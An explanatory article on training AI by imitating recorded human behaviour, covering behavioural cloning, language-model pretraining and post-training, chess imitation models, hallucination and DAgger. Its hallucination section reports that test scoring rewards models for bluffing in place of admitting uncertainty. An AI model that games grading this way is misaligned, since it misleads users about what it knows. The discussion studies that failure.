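# Training AI Systems on Human Behaviour Instead of Programming Them

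## Writing a program and training one

Training an AI system on human behaviour means fitting a program to records of what people did, so that it makes roughly the same choices. The older way to make software is to write the rules the computer must follow. Developers of chat assistants, translation services and many driving systems now rely mostly on fitting programs to such records. They usually add further training in which the system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

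### Stopping at a junction

A car approaches a red light at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. One engineer controls it with designed software, meaning a program whose behaviour follows from rules that people wrote and can read. A car at speed v needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d to stop within a distance d. She decides that 2.5 metres per second squared is comfortable and writes a rule that brakes the car if the light is red and v²/2d has reached 2.5. At this speed, that happens 39 metres before the line. Anyone who reads the code can predict what the car will do, and if passengers complain she can change the 2.5 to 2. But the rule doesn't account for wet roads or a lorry close behind. Each needs its own rule, and the rules start to interfere with one another.

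Another engineer starts from recordings. Instruments in a few hundred cars have logged, several times a second, the distance to the line and whether the driver's foot was on the brake. Each log is a demonstration: a record of the situations a person met and what the person did in each. From these he fits a policy, which is a rule, written or learned, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (The hand-written rule is a policy too, with probabilities of zero and one.)

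A toy policy for this junction needs only one adjustable number. Call it D, the distance at which a driver doing 50 is as likely to be braking as not, and let the probability of braking at distance d be

P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − D)/10))

which is close to zero far from the line and climbs towards one near it. D is a parameter, a number that training sets. The engineer starts it at an arbitrary 20 metres. In the first recording a driver 30 metres out has her foot on the brake, and the policy gave that action a probability of only 0.27. The loss puts a figure on the error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, here 1.31; a certain and correct prediction would have a loss of zero.

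Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as D changes. The training program moves D a little in the direction that lowers the loss, here to 23.7 metres, and the probability the policy gives to what the driver did rises to 0.35. In the next recording, a driver 60 metres out is not braking. The policy already gave braking a probability of 0.03 there, so D moves back by only 13 centimetres. Repeating this over all the recordings is called gradient descent, and D ends up near the distance at which the recorded drivers tended to start braking.

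The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) describes the same loop for systems of any size in *The New Associationism*. He calls it supervised learning. The training data pair each input with a correct output, and many small adjustments shrink the gap between the system's outputs and the correct ones. A real driving policy takes in camera images and may have many millions of parameters, arranged in the layers of a neural network. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all of them at once.

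At that size the fitted policy can do things that nobody wrote down. If the recorded drivers braked earlier in the rain, and rain is visible in the images, the policy can learn to do the same. It can also learn a habit of rolling over the line. No single parameter now stands for the braking distance, so an engineer who dislikes the result can't fix it by changing a value such as 2.5. He has to change the recordings or the loss and train again.

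### Text as recorded behaviour

A language model is a policy of this kind for text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "the driver stopped at the red", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is low if it assigned a high probability to the token the writer used. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, states the objective as maximizing the sum, over all positions in a text, of the logarithm of the probability of the actual next token given the tokens before it.

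Rothschild points out that nobody has to label anything for this, because the document itself contains the right answer at every position. Developers can therefore use almost any text, and they use a lot of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the model the company released in September, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with material from partners and examples of office work that OpenAI made with experienced professionals.

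Most writing records human behaviour, because a person chose each next word. It records less than the driving log does, since it leaves out most of what the writer saw and wanted. OpenAI also lists synthetic text among its training data, some of it generated by its own earlier models, so a new model partly imitates an older model's imitation of human writing.

### What "trial and error" means

In the car example, gradient descent compared a prediction with a recording and corrected the parameters, which Rothschild calls learning by error correction. This can look like trial and error, because the model guesses and the parameters change when the guess is wrong, but the car never drove anywhere.

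In reinforcement learning (RL), the car learns from its own attempts, without recordings of a driver. In a simulator, it tries braking at 25 metres, then at 35, then at 45. After each run, a program awards a score, called the reward, which takes off points for crossing the line, harsh braking and lost time. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. The car may settle on a braking point that no human driver uses. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning by rewards and punishments without considering the mind's inner workings. "Trial and error" properly describes this process, in which the system tries actions and finds out which of them score well.

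A recording of a driver carries more information than a score. It gives the driver's action at every moment, so the system can be corrected in a specific direction at each one. A score is one number for a whole run and doesn't show which of the hundred small choices in it was responsible for the result. Rothschild's example is chess, where the raw signal is a win or a loss at the end of a long game, with nothing to mark the good moves.

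Rothschild also notes that the division isn't clean, because much RL with neural networks includes supervised learning. In temporal-difference learning, for instance, a network learns to predict how well the current position will turn out, using its own estimates from later in the game as the correct answers. On this basis Rothschild argues that supervised learning is the central method of modern AI, including game-playing systems. That seems a fair description of how these systems learn, but the difference that matters for human behaviour remains, which is whether the training signal comes from what a person did or from a score for what the system did.

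### Why people turned to training

People often can't state the rules behind their own skills. A driver who has stopped at thousands of red lights probably can't say at what distance she brakes, and she may be even less able to say how she knew a cyclist was about to swerve. People also recognise faces and finish sentences without being able to explain how. A programmer therefore has no rules to write down, but developers can still train a system on recordings of people using these skills.

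The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, turned to training for a different reason, the amount of work programming would take. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and he guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people writing a thousand digits of program a day, as he did, would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if they threw nothing away, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

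Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. The "child machine" would have little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. This would work much as evolution does but faster, because the experimenter can work out the cause of a weakness. Part of the teaching would use what would now be called reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. Turing had experimented with one small machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

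Today's networks do start out nearly blank, but Turing greatly underestimated how much teaching they would need. He assumed, as a first approximation, that a machine would need about as much as a human child, whereas current systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters in a lifetime.

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described training as an industry's ordinary practice. He used "Software 1.0" for code that people write line by line. For Software 2.0, people specify a goal and the rough architecture of a network, and an optimisation procedure finds parameters that meet the goal. The dataset serves as the source code. If the program fails in a rare case, such as a junction in fog, developers add labelled examples of fog where they would once have added a line of code. Karpathy's goals included matching a set of examples and winning at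 Go, so his term covers both imitation and RL. His main claim was that for a large portion of real problems, collecting the data, or at least recognising good behaviour, is much easier than writing the program.

He backed this with cases in which learned systems had overtaken older ones:

- In image recognition, networks trained on large collections of pictures replaced visual features that engineers had devised.
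- Speech recognition and speech synthesis went the same way, and neural networks were quickly becoming dominant in machine translation.
- In Go, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, had become by far the strongest player, ahead of every hand-coded program.

Karpathy was an enthusiast, and some of his "before" cases were not sets of hand-written rules. In phrase-based translation and the older speech recognisers, people designed the structure, but the numbers already came from data. His list is therefore better evidence that results improved as learning took over more of the design than that training outperforms hand-written rules. He also acknowledged that people might have to choose between a model they understand that is 90 per cent accurate and one they don't understand that is 99 per cent accurate.

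Scripted chatbots, which match a user's words against handwritten patterns, never got far beyond the topics their writers foresaw. Next-token prediction, at sufficient scale, produced systems that can translate, summarise and hold general conversations, which Rothschild counts among the field's more startling discoveries. It would have been reasonable to expect such systems to need grammar, annotated meanings and explicit feedback on their mistakes. Rothschild notes that as late as 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why networks of this type would never explain structured thought. Training does not always succeed, however, and by Rothschild's account deep networks still fail to recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them.

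### The order of training in a present-day assistant

Turing doubted that rewards and punishments were enough to educate a pupil. He reasoned that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Developers of language models also use scores for only part of training. They begin with text, which supplies a correction at every token, and add scores near the end.

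The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, has released the data and the intermediate versions for every stage of one such model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give this order:

1. Pretraining: next-token prediction on general text, about 5.5 trillion tokens for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters.
2. Midtraining and long-context extension: more prediction, first on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen areas such as mathematics and code, then on long documents.
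3. Supervised fine-tuning: prediction once more, now on examples of good responses to instructions.
4. Preference tuning: training on pairs of responses, one better than the other.
5. Reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks and receives a reward, in many cases from a program that can check the answer.

Steps 1 and 2 produce the base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, says this model contains a great deal of knowledge but can do almost nothing with it on command. The later stages are together called post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days, even though the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

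Other developers keep the outline but vary the later steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents the same sequence in another open model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL as the standard recipe, then adds on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the model's own attempts. Preference tuning varies most. The classic version trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons and then runs RL against it, while Olmo's version adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the results. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who do use human feedback usually update the comparisons and the reward model repeatedly.

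Companies that sell closed models publish less detail, but what they publish is consistent with this account. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes pretraining, then post-training and fine-tuning to turn the model into an assistant, and mentions paid workers who choose between outputs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) attributes its models' step-by-step reasoning to reinforcement learning.

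RL comes late in training because it can only make more likely what the model already does occasionally. A randomly initialised network would almost never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Ettinger and colleagues did train one variant by RL straight from the base model, without fine-tuning or preference tuning in between. But they had already trained that base model on trillions of tokens of text, and had deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into its midtraining data to prepare it for the later stages.

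## Copying recorded human behaviour

The stopping policy at the junction learned by giving a higher probability to whatever the recorded driver had done. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system acquires a policy from records of someone else's behaviour. It takes three steps:

1. Record many pairs, each made up of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it.
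2. Write π(a|s) for the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, and adjust the policy's parameters to maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over all the recorded pairs.
3. In use, feed in the current situation, read off the probabilities and draw an action from them.

Maximising the sum in step 2 is the same as minimising the total negative log-likelihood over all the recordings. Negative log-likelihood is the loss used in the junction example.

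Next-token prediction maximises this same sum over text, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes behavioural cloning as its equivalent in sequential decision-making. Fine-tuning on written demonstrations maximises the same sum on different data. If a paid writer answers the question "Why is the sky blue?", the situation is the question plus the part of the answer already written, and the action is the writer's next token. So a base model is a behavioural clone of the people who wrote its training text, and fine-tuning makes it a clone of the people who wrote the demonstrations.

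The sum counts good and bad actions in the same way, so a driver who brakes too late contributes to it just as a careful driver does. Each term covers a single action, so the loss doesn't account for small errors that accumulate once the system acts for itself. The next section covers this problem.

A recording also shows what the expert chose without showing how likely that choice was. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. The learner receives the expert's choice, "turn right", but not the fact that the expert would have turned right 80 per cent of the time. It can estimate these probabilities only by pooling many choices made in similar situations, and whether it estimates them correctly depends on how the engineer sets up the policy.

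### Left, right or straight into it

Suppose a skip stands in the middle of a wide road. Of the recorded drivers, 70 per cent pass it on the left and 30 per cent on the right. Left is coded as −1 and right as +1, and the skip fills the road from −0.5 to +0.5.

Steering is a continuous quantity, so an engineer might have the policy output one number x and train it to minimise the squared error. The average loss is then

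0.7(x + 1)² + 0.3(x − 1)² = x² + 0.8x + 1

which is smallest at x = −0.4, the average of the recorded actions. The car hits the skip. By this measure that is the best available answer, with a loss of 0.84 against 1.2 for passing on the left as most drivers did. More recordings would only pin down −0.4 more precisely.

Now suppose the policy outputs a probability q for left and 1 − q for right, and is trained with the log loss. Its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7, which matches the proportion of drivers who went left. The average loss is then 0.611 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A more confident policy that assigns 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right has a lower loss on the drivers who went left, but its loss on each of the others rises from 1.204 to 2.303, raising its average to 0.765. No policy can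 get below 0.611 here, because the drivers differ and the recorded situation doesn't show why.

Squared error is what the log loss becomes when the policy can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width. The crash happens because such a policy cannot represent "left or right, but not between".

A trained policy can choose actions by sampling from its predicted probabilities or by always taking the most likely action. If 70 per cent of recorded drivers went left and 30 per cent went right, sampling sends about 700 of every 1,000 cars left and 300 right, while always taking the most likely action sends all 1,000 left. Always going left matches the next human driver 70 per cent of the time. Sampling matches when both go left (0.7²) or both go right (0.3²), which happens 58 per cent of the time. Scoring the methods by how often they match therefore favours the one that never goes right,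 even though it loses the variety in human behaviour.

Developers can also use a setting called temperature (τ) to choose a point between sampling from the policy's probabilities and always taking the most likely action. It usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely action approaches one.

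Robot engineers regularly meet the skip problem. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrators who steer a robot's hand around an obstacle on either side, and a regression policy that collapses the two routes into one. Sorting actions into bins avoids this but makes the movement coarse. Policies that sample smooth movements can represent both routes, but if they sample afresh at every step, the hand may switch back and forth between them. The paper's method first makes the coarse choice, always taking the most likely option, and then generates the fine movement within it. Always taking the most likely option is less faithful to the demonstrators, but the method succeeded 72 per cent of the time on average across 18 simulated tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the best of the other methods.

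### From a van to a chessboard

Behavioural cloning has steered real vehicles since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University to drive a converted van. The version he described in 1989 took a 30 by 32 pixel video image and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each standing for a steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. Because each direction had its own unit, the network could in principle score both left and right highly without merging them into straight ahead. Pomerleau first trained the network on artificial pictures of roads. By 1991 a later version could learn from a person's driving in about five minutes, and it drove at up to 20 miles an hour.

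ALVINN had to keep a van on the road, which a system can do without steering exactly as its teacher would. Chess allows a much stricter comparison between a program and the people it copies, because websites record every position and move from an enormous number of games, along with a rating of each player's strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a program can predict which move a person of a given rating will play.

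Existing chess programs were poor at predicting human moves. People had long made these programs beatable by limiting how far ahead they search, but a program that wins as often as a weak player does not necessarily play the same moves. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and the strongest versions were the best predictors for players at almost every level. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent, and none of its versions was much better at predicting players of one rating than another.

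McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the type of neural network that Leela uses and trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They trained nine models, collectively called Maia, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia predicts the most likely human move from the position and the preceding moves, without searching ahead. When the researchers added a little search, which is essential to strong play, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

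They tested the models on about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out opening moves that players tend to memorise and rushed moves at the end. The five models with published peak figures reached accuracies between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent, each on players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia was also nearly always better than Leela at predicting blunders. So the models had learned patterns specific to a skill level, including its mistakes, which weakening a strong engine had failed to produce.

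Later work replaced the nine models with one. *Maia-2* (2024) takes the ratings of both players as an input and learned from 169 million games, or 9.1 billion positions. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They compare the generations on a single set of 884,049 positions from fast games:

| System | Parameters | Human moves matched |
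|---|---|---|
| Maia (closest of the nine models) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie, a model of move sequences, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one raised its accuracy substantially, but adding earlier positions brought no significant further gain. Under the rules of chess, most of that history is irrelevant to which move is best. It still helps predict what people will play, because players follow plans and reveal their weaknesses.

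It is hard to say how good 57 per cent is, because nobody knows what a perfect copy would score in chess. At the skip, a perfect copy of the drivers would score only 70 per cent by this measure. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticises move accuracy for ignoring the natural variability of human choices. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also reports perplexity, which takes the probabilities into account. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, and at the skip it would be 1.84, as if the policy were choosing among 1.84 equally likely options.

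Some of that variability comes from differences between individuals. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 of them. With about 1,000 games, the unadjusted Maia was often better. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, first learns from a pool of prototype players with long records and then finds where a new player fits among them. *Matilda* reports that Maia4All needs only about 20 games. A model of the average 1500-rated player therefore leaves out habits that a model could predict if it had some information about who is playing.

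### Whether a copy can beat the people it copied

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that people are often confused about whether a system can outperform the expert it imitates. They answer that it generally cannot, because imitation aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, not to find better strategies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows an exception that depends on how the system picks its action.

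When several experts contribute equally to unlimited training data, the policy that minimises the log loss is the average of the experts' probabilities. A copy that samples from this average has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' expected scores. For example, a copy of three players with expected scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has an expected score of 0.6. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the copy's expected score can't be higher than the best expert's.

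At low temperature, the copy can choose better moves than the players it learned from. Suppose a position has five sensible moves, one of them best. Each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, 15 per cent each. If the copy learns these probabilities and samples from them directly, it also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 64 per cent of the time, and if it always takes the most likely move, it does so every time. The players' mistakes are spread over four moves while their good choices all fall on one, so taking the most likely move works as a majority vote. This works even with only one expert, provided the errors are random. It also works for specialists. If one player is sound in the opening and erratic later, and another is the reverse, the vote can pick out the sound choices of both.

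Here the policy averages the probabilities and keeps every move distinct. In the collision with the skip, squared error had averaged the actions themselves, which produced an action that nobody had taken.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess games from Lichess written out as text. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the text, without giving them the board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At temperatures near zero, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third stayed at about the level of the best players in its training data.

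The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

The researchers suggest that the third model failed because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. They found that choices were less varied in the higher-rated games, as this explanation requires, although they could measure variety only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. The explanation is plausible but is based on only three models.

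Choosing the most common move fails when most players make the same mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of players grab a pawn in a position where doing so loses the queen. A copy that samples will make the same mistake 60 per cent of the time, and one that takes the most likely move will make it every time. Low temperature makes common errors more frequent, just as it does common insights, and it can't promote a move that none of the players would consider. Zhang and colleagues state that their result concerns the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a copy can find solutions beyond a human expert.

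### Answers without the knowledge behind them

The learner often has less information than the people it copies. For example, a driver slows before a blind bend because she knows there is a school beyond it, but the recording contains only the bend and the braking. If one in ten blind bends in the recordings has a school beyond it, the learner may learn to brake at blind bends a tenth of the time. It would then brake for no reason at some bends and drive fast past some of the schools.

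Much the same happens with text. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth or has looked it up, so they state it without hedging. People who don't know the date rarely begin the sentence. A language model therefore learns, correctly, that "she was born on" is followed by a specific date. If the person appeared in the training text, the model may have learned the date too. If not, it can still copy the writers' confidence and produce a plausible date without the knowledge they had.

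Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They also analyse a case in which the training text contains no errors. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possibilities, so there is no pattern to learn. The text gives either that answer or "I don't know". A model trained on this text can still give false answers, because an "I don't know" in the data shows that the writer didn't know the answer and carries no information about what the model has learned. If the questions ask for birthdays, then for a person it has never come across, the model with the lowest expected log loss says "I don't know" about as often as the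 writers did and divides the remaining probability evenly among the 365 dates. When it does give a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has missed. Kalai and colleagues estimate that from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new from the share of things seen only once so far. With probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate of the trained model satisfies

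error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. For birthdays and a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point. So if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a well-calibrated base model should get roughly 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong.

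The δ term allows a model to avoid errors by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate human writing very poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Their bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of text well, which is the aim of pretraining. The log loss pushes models towards calibration for the same reason that it favoured 0.7 over 0.9 at the skip.

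Missing knowledge is only part of their explanation. They also blame:

- Models that represent a task poorly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", possibly because it handles text as tokens and not as letters. The related reasoning model R1, which spells the word out, counts reliably.
- Questions that no feasible computation can answer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.
- Distribution shift, when a question differs from anything in the training data.
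- Errors in the training text, which the model copies along with everything else.

Whether the last of these counts as hallucination depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia has not hallucinated when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

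Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests are rewarding bluffing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model could expect to gain by answering only if it was more than 90 per cent likely to be right. They base this part of their argument on how tests award points, and do not show by experiment how much of the problem new scoring would remove.

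A model can also have more information than the person it imitates. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the chess model Maia-2 on more than a million positions where it blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. A novice who misses a threat has often not seen it. To test whether the model's internal state also lacked information about the threat, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts from that state. Their average accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating setting.

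They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, using the best moves as targets. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves on positions not used in training rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The researchers had picked positions that Maia-2 already solves at its highest setting, so the figure doesn't measure its chess in general. It does show that in these positions, Maia-2 played the novice's blunder even though it had the information needed for the best move, which the novice lacked.

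## Why small copying errors grow, and how practice corrects them

A cloned driving policy learns from situations that human drivers got into. Once it controls the car, its own actions determine which situations come next. Suppose it steers a little wide on a bend and ends up closer to the kerb than any recorded driver did. The recordings contain no example of steering back from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. This is another case of distribution shift, here caused by the learner. Researchers call this build-up of mistakes compounding error.

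Language models have the same problem. A model that makes a small mistake in the third line of a calculation has to continue from text that few competent writers would have produced.

### From one mistake to many

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action on 1 per cent of steps in familiar situations, and never recovers from its first mistake, so every later step is bad too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Summing this over all the steps gives the expected number of bad ones, which is 0.53 in a task of 10 steps and 37.2 in a task of 100. Making the task ten times longer therefore leads to about seventy times as many bad steps. If the policy made mistakes just as often but recovered at once, the expected numbers would be only 0.1 and 1.

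Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit on this growth in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

- π is the learned policy and π* is the expert's.
- T is the number of steps in the task.
- J is the expected total cost of running a policy for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
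- ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets.

T is squared because the learner can first depart from the expert at any of T steps, and a departure can spoil up to T steps. Until it departs, the learner is in the same situations as the expert, so the average chance of a first departure at each step is at most ε. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most T × ε × T, or εT².

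| Steps (T) | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

The bound is about twice the true figure for the short task. At 100 steps it is no better than the obvious limit of 100 bad steps. But no general bound based on ε alone can avoid quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output, so a second slip can cancel the first. Even with such cancellation, an ε of 1 per cent leads to 28.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps.

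Developers usually test a cloned policy on recordings kept out of training. The expert chose all the situations in those recordings, so the test estimates ε but does not show what the policy does after a mistake.

### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Let the expert drive, record each situation with the expert's action, and train a first policy. So far this is ordinary behavioural cloning.
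2. Put the learner in control and record the situations it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations. Her answers become the correct actions, whatever the learner did.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, test the policies from every round and keep the best.

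If the first policy drifts towards the kerb, the expert labels those moments "steer left", and the next policy has examples of how to get back. Optionally, the expert also takes the controls for a share of the steps that shrinks each round. This helps because early policies spend time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

Keeping the old data matters for the proof. Picking whichever policy does best on everything so far is a well-studied strategy, and over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. From this Ross and colleagues show that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

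J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The last term doesn't grow with T. The new error rate, ε_N, is that of the best available policy on the situations that arose during training, most of which the learners reached themselves. It can be higher than ε, because a simple policy may not match the expert in all those extra situations.

DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road, the expert might need three steps to straighten a drifting car, so u is 3. If ε_N is 1 per cent, a task of 100 steps then costs about 3 more than the expert's own driving. On a cliff road, a wrong turn can ruin every remaining step, and the expert has no way back to demonstrate. Then u is about 100, the extra cost can again reach 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Theorists call the possibility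 of correcting a wrong action recoverability.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear policy learned from about 1,000 examples, or one lap, per round. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

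In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Cloning stopped improving here too. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no example of what to do when Mario was pressed against one, and it often stayed there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those positions with the action it would take, and the policies learned to get out. On stages about 4,250 units long, they travelled 2,980 on average. This rose to 3,030 when the planner took the controls half the time in the second round and half as often in each round after that, probably because the early data then contained fewer examples of Mario stuck in one place.

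The gain was smaller in a third test, in which the program read handwritten words letter by letter and its previous guess was only a small part of its input. A program trained by cloning, using the correct previous letters, identified 83.6 per cent of characters, while one trained with DAgger identified 85.5 per cent.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T²ε bound became a standard argument for consulting experts during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the argument is weaker than it seemed. They start with a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same situation. If the learner minimises the log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ its shortfall is

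J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

Here J measures reward instead of cost, R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task matters only through R. If each of the T steps can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

For example, with a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and a δ of 1 per cent, the shortfall is at most about 1.5 in a task of 100 steps and 15 in a task of 1,000.

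The proof works because the log loss, added up over a recording, measures how probable the policy makes the complete run. A policy that makes a random mistake on 1 per cent of steps goes wrong somewhere in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. It therefore makes the expert's faultless runs improbable, and a moderate number of recordings is enough to reject it. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the learned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If that chance is 1 per cent, then even if every step of such a run is bad, the expected number of bad steps is 1 in a 100-step run and 10 in a 1,000-step run. The policy in the earlier example would still do as badly as calculated, but under these conditions training with enough recordings wouldn't produce it.

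The result has two important conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must contain the expert's policy.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as language models and nearly all practical imitation systems do. If each step had its own separate policy, the logarithm of |Π| would grow with T, and the quadratic growth would return.

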